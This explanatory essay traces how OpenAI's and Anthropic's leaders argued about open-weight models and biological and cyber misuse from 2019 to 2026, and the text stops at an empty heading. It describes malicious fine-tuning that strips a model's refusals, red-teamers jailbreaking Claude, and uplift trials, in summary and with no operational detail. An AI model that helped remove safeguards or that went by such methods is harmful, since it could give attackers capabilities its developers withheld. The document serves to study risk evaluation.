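# Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders on open-weight AI models and the risk of catastrophic misuse

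## Open-weight models and OpenAI's move to closed release, 2019 to 2024

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. AI developers disagree about whether the most capable models should ever be released this way, since someone planning a biological or cyber attack could download them. Two leading figures in the dispute are Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Both have warned of such attacks, Amodei most prominently before the US Senate in July 2023. Both companies also earn their money mainly from models whose weights they keep private, so their commercial interests and safety arguments often support the same decisions, and distinguishing the two takes some care.

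### What a download changes

A language model is a long calculation that turns text into a prediction of the next word. Its weights are the numbers in that calculation that training has adjusted. OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion of them. Anyone with the file of weights and a suitable computer can run the model without asking permission. The developer may also publish the training data and code. Strictly, "open source" implies more than published weights, but Altman and others often use the term for any model that people can download.

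With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's computers. Users send text and get text back, either through an app such as ChatGPT or an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software call the model.

The difference affects safeguards first of all. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but further training, known as fine-tuning, can undo the refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this to OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They added training that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while scores on a benchmark of difficult science questions stayed about the same. They had OpenAI's in-house training tools, but other researchers had already removed the refusals from open models by simpler methods, and "uncensored"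 versions of many such models are publicly available. Closed models have imperfect safeguards too. Kahn (2023) reported in the business magazine Fortune that users could still push GPT-4 past its guardrails at launch. But a developer who finds such a flaw in a closed model can at least patch it for every user at once.

A developer can also monitor how people use a closed model. In a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to detect and cut off state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in their operations. The company noted that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI. The example supports the claim that developers can detect misuse of closed models, but it is weaker evidence that cutting off access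 prevented harm, because OpenAI did not estimate how much the models had helped the hackers or how easily they could switch to other tools.

A company can also close an account or take a hosted model offline, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied. A dangerous ability discovered a year after release therefore stays in circulation.

### The case for openness

The simplest argument for open-weight models is cost. SiliconANGLE reported in 2026 that open-weight models from Chinese companies are far cheaper to run than the leading American closed models, and that users can modify them and run them on whatever infrastructure they choose. The savings depend on the model's size, though. When OpenAI put its GPT-3 models behind an API, it argued that they were so expensive to run that publishing them would have helped hardly anyone except larger companies.

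Researchers need a model's weights to study its internals, which they cannot do if they can only query it. OpenAI's 2024 comment acknowledged this benefit, and also that users can adapt open-weight models and run them on their own devices. Some customers do not want to depend on a supplier's service. Fortune (2025) reported that Naveen Rao, an AI executive at the software company Databricks, thought an open-weight model would give OpenAI a presence among customers who want neither ChatGPT nor its API.

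The argument from competition is that if a handful of companies control a very powerful technology, everyone else must accept their prices and rules. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, said preventing such concentrated power was the main reason to open-source AI, even as he explained why OpenAI had stopped doing so.

### Uplift, marginal risk and thresholds

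*Uplift* is how much a model improves a person's ability to cause harm compared with the tools they already have. *Marginal risk* is what a model's release adds beyond what available models already make possible. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which a company's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Suppose that 100 untrained people attempt a dangerous laboratory procedure. With a search engine and textbooks, 5 succeed. With the best open-weight model already available, 12 succeed, and with a new model that a company is considering releasing, 14 do. The new model's uplift over the search engine and textbooks is 9 extra successes, while the marginal risk of releasing it is only 2. The company's capability threshold might be 20 successes.

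The choice of baseline can settle the argument. A company that looks only at marginal risk may find each release harmless, even though four releases in a row, each adding 2, would raise the figure from 12 to 20. A company that used a fixed threshold would catch the fourth release.

OpenAI's policy for severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, sets High and Critical thresholds. In biology, a model reaches High when it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating known biological threats. Anthropic's equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Policy, whose ASL-3 safeguards mainly address chemical and biological weapons.

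### GPT-2 and GPT-3

OpenAI first held back a language model on February 14, 2019, when it announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* but declined to release the full version. It was worried about misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse, spam and phishing, and did not raise biological weapons as a concern. The post's seven authors included Sutskever and three future founders of Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, who was then at OpenAI. They called the decision an experiment, said they were not sure it was right, and acknowledged that other researchers had the skill to reproduce the model.

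In May OpenAI gave the experiment a name, staged release: it would publish successively larger versions and look for misuse in between. The version from February was MIT Technology Review's "merely 8%" of the full size. A version with about 355 million parameters followed in May and one with 774 million in August. The full model came out in November. (Some press accounts misdate GPT-2 to 2020, among them Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*.)

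Outside partners, including researchers at Cornell, tested the models. In August, OpenAI reported Cornell's finding that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. By then, more than five groups had told the company that they had replicated GPT-2. When Cornell compared model sizes, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the 774-million-parameter version scored 6.72. OpenAI took the small gap as a reason to release the full model, an example of marginal-risk reasoning before the term was in common use.

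Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies. OpenAI released the weights anyway, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". OpenAI's finding deserves only moderate confidence, because nobody can monitor what people do with a downloaded model, and the company acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

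OpenAI offered GPT-3, the much more capable successor to GPT-2, only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: selling access would pay for research, safety and policy work; the models were too large for most organisations to run; and a service would let the company respond to misuse, which is hard to do once a model is public. OpenAI reviewed each application before it went live and promised to cut off customers who used the model for harassment, spam or deception. Safety was therefore part of the explanation from the beginning, though revenue was listed first. OpenAI kept its main language models closed but continued to publish weights for other kinds of model, including Whisper, which transcribes speech.

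### Sutskever's account of the change

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without publishing its weights, and the technical report also omitted the model's size, training data and training method, citing "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Critics mocked the company's name. Elon Musk, another co-founder, had already complained that OpenAI, which he meant to be open source, had become a closed, profit-maximising company.

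"Flat out, we were wrong," Sutskever told The Verge about OpenAI's earlier openness, as quoted in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023). He argued that open-sourcing AI made no sense if it was going to become extremely powerful, and that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years. But he also said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He likewise told Kahn that the secrecy around GPT-4 was mainly meant to stop rivals from quickly copying the work, and that safety would become a reason later, as the models grew more capable.

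Sutskever explained his reasoning at more length in April, in Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023). He said open-sourcing was "a great thing" when capabilities were low. At the other extreme, he described an AI that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, handling the paperwork, the hiring and the experiments. He said releasing a model would become "obviously irresponsible" at some point between the two, though people could debate where. When the host asked whether this reasoning or money had driven OpenAI's decision to close its models, he replied that the field was still in its "competitive phase".

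Sutskever was unusually candid in separating these motives, and his answer limits how far safety can explain OpenAI's closed releases. His case for closure applied to models that did not exist yet. By his own account, the models OpenAI was withholding at the time were not capable enough for safety to be the deciding reason. The misuse the company had cited in 2020 was real but less serious, closer to spam than to dangerous work in a biological laboratory.

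### Altman asks for licences

On May 16, 2023, Altman took the idea of a dividing line to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Developers would have to pass specific safety tests before deploying a model, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit compliance.

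When Senator Mazie Hirono asked how such a licensing scheme would work, Altman said that existing systems did not require a new licensing agency. He had in mind systems approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. In his written answers that June, *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) also reminded senators that many existing laws applied to AI.

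Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on where the line would fall. Altman said the easiest measure was the computing power used in training, with a limit that regulators could move as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to define the line by what a model could do, which he thought was harder but more accurate. He wanted to send examples later, but when Ossoff insisted, Altman gave two: a model that could manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, and one that could help create novel biological agents. OpenAI's later High threshold is probably easier to reach than the second, since it concerns known threats rather than new ones.

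Altman wanted only light regulation below the threshold. "We don't wanna stop our open source community," he told Ossoff. He did not want to stop individual researchers or start-ups either, although some rules might still apply to them.

Six days later he, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took the proposal to the international level in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which is about systems even more capable than artificial general intelligence. They proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency that could inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies and open-source projects "below a significant capability threshold" would not need licences or audits. They wrote that existing systems carried risks comparable to those of other internet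 technologies. The Decoder reported that Altman, visiting the Technical University of Munich at about this time, called the progress of open-source AI "really good" and again suggested that past some level of performance people would have to think about it differently.

These statements protect small developers from a burden that OpenAI could bear but they could not. They are much less clear about open-weight models above the threshold. A regulator can have a closed model switched off by revoking its licence, but revoking the licence for a published model would stop only the developer's next release and leave every existing copy running. A strict version of Altman's scheme would therefore nearly ban open weights above the threshold, though he did not say this to Ossoff and the May post did not address it.

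### The explanation of 2024

OpenAI's comment to the NTIA, dated March 27, 2024, is a company statement without Altman's name on it. By then Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models, and OpenAI wrote that the best American AI industry would include both open and closed releases. It defended keeping its own flagship models closed on safety grounds, saying that offering them as a service had let it keep finding and reducing risks after launch, as it had with the state-backed hackers. In this defence it did not mention the competitive motive that Sutskever had put first a year earlier, and it mentioned revenue only in a quotation from the 2020 announcement.

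For the time being, OpenAI's own risk assessments gave only modest support to the safety case for closed release. Its study of whether GPT-4 could help someone create a biological threat had found no significant marginal risk. OpenAI wrote that open-weight developers might be unable to rely on safeguards, but that this had "limited consequences" while even OpenAI's most capable models did not rate as especially risky. It proposed that developers test for catastrophic risks only when a model cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to build, whether or not they planned to publish the weights. For an open release, it said, the tests should include fine-tuning the model as an attacker might.

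OpenAI also expected the abilities of the best models to spread widely eventually, whatever any single company decided. It therefore wanted governments to prepare by giving operators of critical infrastructure early access to new models for cyber-defence and by improving the screening of synthetic DNA orders. If that forecast is right, keeping weights closed gives people time to build such defences, and its value depends on whether they do.

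## Amodei's 2023 warning to the Senate and how the forecast fared

On July 25, 2023, ten weeks after Altman's appearance, Amodei testified before the same Senate subcommittee. He focused on biological agents, which Altman had mentioned only when a senator pressed him for examples. Amodei warned that within two to three years, AI systems might be able to help many more people carry out a large-scale biological attack. That period ended in July 2026, so his forecast can now be compared with the evidence, much of which comes from Anthropic itself.

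### The study behind the warning

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. He described bias, privacy and misinformation as existing problems, and systems that might escape human control as a longer-term risk. The medium-term risk was the misuse of models that had become good at science and engineering, especially in biology, and he asked the senators to focus on that.

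Amodei's evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published the day after his testimony, describes the method. Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with the experts, who questioned its model through a private interface without the monitoring that covered public users. They also learned to "jailbreak" the model by phrasing requests to get around its refusals. Amodei told the Senate that some steps in causing biological harm require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The study tested whether a model could supply that knowledge. The model could fill in some of the steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". It seldom gave expert-level answers in most areas but did so more often in others, and Anthropic saw signs that larger models were more capable.

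Amodei then estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, his figures imply growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year. He argued that if progress continued in a straight line, there was a substantial risk that systems two to three years away would "fill in all the missing pieces".

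The extrapolation was looser than the arithmetic makes it seem. The growth figures describe what goes into a model, and Amodei did not measure how many more steps a model would master for each tenfold increase. Anthropic also kept the detailed findings secret, for understandable reasons, so outsiders could not check them. The study had not measured uplift, and Anthropic listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. In July 2023 it knew much less about how far its model's answers would help anyone than about what the model could say. It estimated that the effects were "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

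Amodei's written forecast applies "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". His spoken forecast was starker. In his opening statement, as printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he left out that condition and ended the sentence with "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks". He had probably not changed his mind, because moments later he described the safeguards on Anthropic's own models, and near the end of the hearing he named 2025 and 2026 as the years by which the country needed restraints on what people could do with AI.

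The condition matters a great deal for open-weight models because users can remove their safeguards. Even if Claude's safeguards worked perfectly, the written warning would apply to an equally capable model with published weights. In both versions of the forecast, Amodei described what AI systems would be able to do and did not predict an attack.

### What Amodei said about open source

Amodei said little about open models in his written testimony. He warned that even if responsible companies made their models safe, bad actors could build their own, steal one, or "repurpose open-source models if powerful enough open-source models become available". He also said the United States should secure the supply chain for AI, in which he included trained models as well as chips and the machines that make them. He wrote that models were vulnerable to "export" through cybertheft or "uncontrolled release".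 To address this, he recommended better cybersecurity at AI companies, which would not stop a company from publishing its weights on purpose.

Amodei wrote that new models should have to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" during development and again before release, with misuse that threatened national security as the first priority. He wanted Congress to consider making the tests compulsory for all models, whereas Altman's licensing plan had exempted developers below a threshold. Amodei accepted that compulsory testing might slow AI development substantially. He suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology as the overseer but told the senators he was open to any agency that could act quickly.

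Amodei did not explain how examiners should test an open-weight model. Testing it with its refusals intact would miss what a user could get from it after some fine-tuning. If examiners removed the refusals first, a model with dangerous knowledge could hardly pass, and the test would amount to a ban on publishing it.

Late in the afternoon, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, asked about LLaMA, a Meta model whose first version had leaked. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, answered first. He had already suggested that governments could stop the release of more large models of this kind, and he now asked for careful evaluation before any future release.

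Amodei said he strongly shared Bengio's view, but qualified it. He thought open source was good for most sciences and saw room in AI for small and medium-sized open models. He said even the largest open models released by then carried "relatively limited" risks, and he was not sure he objected to them. He was worried about the next few years because the growth of open models was "going down a very dangerous path". Amodei said that once a company releases a model without the controls it has over a hosted one, the model is "entirely out of your hands".

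Amodei accepted that developers might find ways to publish models whose guardrails were more difficult to remove, but he thought this was a much harder problem and wanted the advocates of open release to solve it. He also disliked the term "open source" because it suggested small developers improving one another's work. The models that concerned him came from companies that spent tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars on training, and he thought those companies should have different obligations.

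The technical part of Amodei's argument has held up, as OpenAI's later test on gpt-oss showed. But the argument also suited Anthropic, which sold access to a closed model. Senator Josh Hawley spent much of his time on the danger that a few corporations would control AI, and he questioned Amodei about Google's investment in Anthropic, which the press had reported as $300 million. Hawley did not propose open weights as a remedy, and he had joined Blumenthal in writing to Meta about LLaMA.

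### What the models know

People on both sides of the argument sometimes confuse three claims: that a model knows a great deal of biology, that a novice can use that knowledge successfully in an experiment, and that someone has attempted an attack. Evidence for one of these claims does not show that the next is true.

The models' knowledge has grown about as fast as Amodei expected. By early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic reported in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that within a year Claude had gone from below world-class experts to comfortably above them on a test of virology troubleshooting.

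The evidence on weapons knowledge is more mixed. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, the technical report released with the model in May 2025, describes 33 questions on biological weapons written by biosecurity specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte. Opus 4 gave better answers than experts on 17 of them, one fewer than an earlier Claude model and well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Anthropic warned that the hand-marked scores were unreliable. Still, the model was not close to supplying "all the missing pieces" on this test, though that was a demanding standard.

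### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3, the first time it had applied those safeguards to a model. A model crosses the capability threshold behind them if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measures that help against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2023.

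The most direct evidence was a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, and the group with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, scored 42%. Anthropic reported the uplift, the ratio of each Claude group's score to the internet-only group's, as 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4.

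Anthropic had judged that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 came in under the lower figure, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out ASL-3. That seems reasonable given the size of the groups and the margin of 13 percentage points on both averages. Because the internet group scored 25%, even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4, so the trial could help to clear a model but could not have shown that one had reached 5 times.

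Other tests gave similar but inconclusive results. Deloitte's specialists questioned the models over three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process, though it still made errors that would have caused many real attackers to fail. Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72 on two long virology tasks, with five attempts at each. Anthropic treats a score above 0.80 as evidence that a model has reached the ASL-3 threshold. In the planning trial, every participant made critical mistakes, including those who had Opus 4.

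When Anthropic announced these protections, it wrote that it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require" them. Its policy requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a threshold or when the company cannot show that the model is sufficiently far below it. Opus 4 met the second condition. Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company's chief scientist was similarly tentative, saying that the newest models "might be capable" of helping would-be terrorists. The activation therefore shows that Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger Amodei had described twenty-two months earlier, but not that the danger had arrived.

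The trend in written plans does support Amodei's forecast. Anthropic cites a similarly designed 2023 experiment in which language models made no statistically significant difference to the quality of attack plans. In March 2025 Anthropic reported that its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, gave novices some uplift, although the best plan still contained mistakes that would have made it fail. By the scoring used for Opus 4, Sonnet 3.7 had an uplift of 1.53 times, and Opus 4 reached 2.53 times a few months later.

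Few other developers had published anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and listed a trial only for Anthropic, though it did not count OpenAI's earlier study of GPT-4. Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI were among the companies without one. All three had released open-weight models, whose safeguards are the easiest to remove, so evidence was scarcest for that kind of model.

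### Novices in the laboratory

Someone with a good written plan may still be unable to build a working weapon. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether tests like Anthropic's capture what an amateur could really develop. Much of the doubt concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people find hard to put into words, such as telling by eye whether cells are healthy. Anthropic studied this in 2024 in a pilot with eight people doing basic laboratory work. It found no sign that Claude helped, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge might be a smaller obstacle than many biologists believe. The study was too small, and its tasks too easy, to be strong evidence either way.

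The research organisation Active Site ran a far larger trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes it as the largest and longest of its kind. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, which prevented them from choosing a more flattering one afterwards.

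The models made no detectable difference to that measure, completion of the core tasks. Hong and colleagues report that 5.2% of the group with AI finished them, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe.

This trial is the best evidence against the strong version of Amodei's forecast, but it is less decisive than the percentages suggest, because they correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other. With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed even a doubling of the success rate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points to a positive trend in the more detailed results, where the group with AI did better on 16 of 17 comparisons. But the same people produced all 17 results,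 so the comparisons are not independent evidence, and Active Site acknowledges that the trend was not statistically significant. Exploratory analyses also suggested that the models helped people start tasks and get further through the procedures.

AI helps novices much more clearly with biology tasks done at a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with access to several leading models beat those without on seven of eight sets of computer-based tasks. They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. The models often did better alone than novices did with them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, calls them the most rigorous attempts so far to measure the risk empirically.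 Together, the studies suggest that by mid-2025 AI had removed much of the difficulty of finding and applying information, but little of the difficulty of hands-on laboratory work.

The laboratory trial and Anthropic's trial also focus on novices. A trained biologist already has the manual skills and might need other kinds of help. An outside expert who tested Opus 4 for Anthropic judged it unlikely to help specialists to a seriously concerning degree, but this was only one person's view after two days of testing.

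The models in Active Site's trial date from the beginning of Amodei's window and were old by its end. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that the biology and cybersecurity abilities of this class of models posed "a substantial risk of uplift". This judgement was firmer than the one it had made about Opus 4, but it is a developer's assessment of its own product, and the 2025 trial can neither confirm nor refute it.

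Fable 5 came with the kind of guardrails that Amodei's written forecast had assumed might be missing. They were strict enough to get in the way of ordinary users, because the system often switched to a less capable model when someone asked about biology. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced changes that cut these switches by about 85% in the company's tests.

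### Attempts and attacks

None of these studies documents a biological attack carried out with a model's help. According to The Decoder, Amodei said in July 2026 that AI companies could see from their usage data that people were already trying to misuse closed models for cyber or biological attacks. Such attempts may fail, however, and the report includes no figures that show how serious they were.

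The forecast was about the ability to carry out attacks, so the lack of a documented attack does not refute it. An attack also requires someone to want to carry it out, obtain materials and persist through failures. Forecasters who took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* expected danger to rise less than laboratory success. They thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future trial like Active Site's found a fivefold uplift. Anthropic places biological attacks with AI "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios".

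The available evidence suggests that Amodei was right about the direction of progress and how quickly models would gain expert knowledge. Nobody has shown publicly that models could supply every missing piece by July 2026. He forecast only a "substantial risk" of this, which makes his forecast hard to score, but the laboratory results of 2025 are evidence against the stronger view that it was almost certain to happen.

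### Anthropic on open weights, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's post of July 2023 was more specific about open weights than Amodei's written testimony. The company suspected that, without new kinds of protection, bad actors could extract dangerous biological abilities from smaller or fine-tuned models built on openly available weights, if someone released a capable enough base model. It urged others to prepare for models that had not gone through the kind of testing it had just done. Like Amodei's answer to Blumenthal, the warning concerned sufficiently capable models and did not apply to most open models that existed then.

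The ASL-3 rules of 2025 made this reasoning binding on Anthropic itself. They include classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers on Anthropic's service and block a narrow range of dangerous material. They also include more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at preventing criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's computers, which would slow the copying of such large files. The announcement does not discuss open release, but a company could not publish the weights and still meet these requirements.

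Anthropic did not ask governments to impose the same rule on everyone. Its September 2025 post on biological risk called for developers to publish their safety policies and test results, for more cooperation with government testers, and for better screening of synthetic DNA orders. It proposed no restriction on open weights. This is consistent with Amodei's insistence in July 2026 that Anthropic had never advocated banning them. But the compulsory tests he had recommended to the Senate could still have blocked the release of a sufficiently dangerous open-weight model.

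## Altman's change of position and the gpt-oss release, 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model whose performance and reported low cost startled the American AI industry. Days later, a Reddit user asked Altman whether OpenAI would publish weights too. Altman replied that the company was discussing it, and that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI shared his view, and that the matter was not the company's highest priority. Goldman's later report on the launch left out both caveats, but the programmer Simon Willison preserved the full answer on his blog.

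The answer did not mention safety. In the same session, according to Fortune (2025), Altman called R1 "a very good model" and predicted that OpenAI would stay ahead, but by less than in previous years. DeepSeek had also weakened one of OpenAI's arguments for staying closed. Fortune reported that OpenAI had said Chinese firms would use its open models to improve their own, but by 2025 those firms already had strong open models. Rao, quoted in the same article, warned that OpenAI would lose influence and goodwill if it ignored the open-source community.

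### From announcement to launch

Altman was also reconsidering OpenAI's refusal to publish GPT-2, the first language model it had withheld. In March 2025, he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that GPT-2 had "probably" been totally safe, but that OpenAI had not known this at the time. He regretted some of the company's language and understood why people had taken it for hype and fear-mongering.

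On March 31 Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight reasoning model in the coming months. He wrote that other priorities had come first, but "now it feels important to do" (TMTPost, *Sam Altman Announces OpenAI's First Open-Weight AI Model in Years*, 2025). He promised to evaluate the model under the Preparedness Framework, as OpenAI did with its closed models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that he also promised "extra work" because people would modify the model after release. OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke said the company was examining how outsiders might maliciously fine-tune the model and would not release any model that might pose catastrophic risks (The Decoder, *OpenAI plans to release open-weight reasoning LLM without usage restrictions*).

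At the TED conference in April, Altman said the model would be near the frontier and better than any open model then available. He accepted that some people would use it in ways he or the audience might not like, according to the transcript in The Singju Post. He later named bioterrorism and cybersecurity among the big risks of very powerful models, but did not connect them to the open release.

His view of regulation had changed more sharply. In May he told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous", according to an account quoted in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* by the AI blogger thezvi. Fortune (2025) reported that his testimony hardly mentioned AI safety, which he had brought up dozens of times in 2023. The 2023 licensing plan had exempted models below its threshold, so releasing a modest open-weight model was compatible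 with it. But Altman no longer held that a government agency should decide whether a model was above or below the threshold, and OpenAI made that judgement itself for gpt-oss.

OpenAI postponed the release twice. In June, Altman said unexpected research progress needed more time. In July, he delayed the launch planned for the following week so that OpenAI could run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, according to Gizmodo. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led research at the company, making the same point: "This one can't be deprecated", meaning retired.

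The models came out on August 5. The larger one, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single high-end chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes. In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI rated the larger model about level with o4-mini, one of its smaller closed models, on core reasoning tests.

### The reasons OpenAI gave

At the launch, Altman argued mainly for wide access. He wanted to get AI "into the hands of the most people possible", and thought people should be able to control and modify their own AI and keep their data private. Customers also wanted open models. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had said in March that an API did not let developers build everything they wanted, and in the launch post OpenAI mentioned organisations that needed to keep data on their own premises. Rivals already supplied such customers with open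 models.

The third argument was geopolitical. Altman wanted the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States, based on democratic values". In *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), OpenAI described widely adopted models as a form of soft power and hoped that undecided countries would choose American ones. Wider use of American models could improve safety if it drew users away from models with weaker safeguards, but OpenAI presented it mainly as a matter of influence and values.

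Altman also said OpenAI believed "far more good than bad" would come from the release, the only one of his reasons that directly weighed harm. His example was that gpt-oss-120b did about as well as o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models, on difficult health questions. OpenAI also argued on safety grounds that researchers could study the model's written reasoning, which the company had deliberately not trained to look acceptable. Neither point shows how much the model would help an attacker, and OpenAI relied on a separate study to assess that.

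### Malicious fine-tuning

An attacker can modify an open-weight model after its release. Wallace and colleagues thought this was the main problem, and that developers' usual test of a model's danger, how often it refused unsafe requests, missed it. They therefore trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, a procedure they called malicious fine-tuning. They did not study gpt-oss-20b, which is less capable.

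OpenAI imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The biology version no longer refused requests, could browse the web, and was trained on expert material and on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The cybersecurity version was trained on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a program or system to find hidden text.

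OpenAI then asked whether either version reached the High threshold, and whether releasing gpt-oss would add much to the biological abilities of existing open models. For the first question, it compared the results with those of human experts and o3, which it had judged to be below High. For the second, it compared them with those of three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. The main results below come from the study and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

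| Test | Comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Written questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | Experts: about 20% | Above the experts |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit laboratory knowledge | Strong expert: 63%; most common expert answer: 80% | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Median expert: 42% | Below the experts |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | Strong expert: 36.4% | Below the experts |
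| Professional-level capture the flag | o3 | 3 percentage points below o3 |
| Attacks on five simulated networks | o3: 0% without help | 0% without help |

The released model had scored about zero on the first test because it refused to answer, so fine-tuning exposed a good deal of knowledge that a test of the released version would have missed. The fine-tuned model was weaker at working out why an experiment had failed, even though OpenAI had given it extra training in this. In the study, it beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge and trailed it on the other biology tests. It did about as well as o3 on average on four further sets of questions run by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk.

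In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. The model mismanaged its time, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches, and more hacking practice did not fix these general weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live network probably could not do so unnoticed.

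OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field. On the second question, OpenAI found that at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss on every biology test except the unpublished procedures. There, gpt-oss beat all three rivals by a statistically significant margin, with or without malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI accepted that the release might add slightly to biological capability. It had not fine-tuned the Chinese models or given them the same tools, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added.

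OpenAI filtered dangerous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biological sources. Such filtering could be a safeguard that remains after a model is downloaded. OpenAI expected gpt-oss to do worse at biology than o4-mini, whose biology data had not been cut in this way, but the two did about equally well. This suggests that this amount of filtering does little to limit a model's ability in biology, though a stricter filter might do more.

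### What the outside reviewers changed

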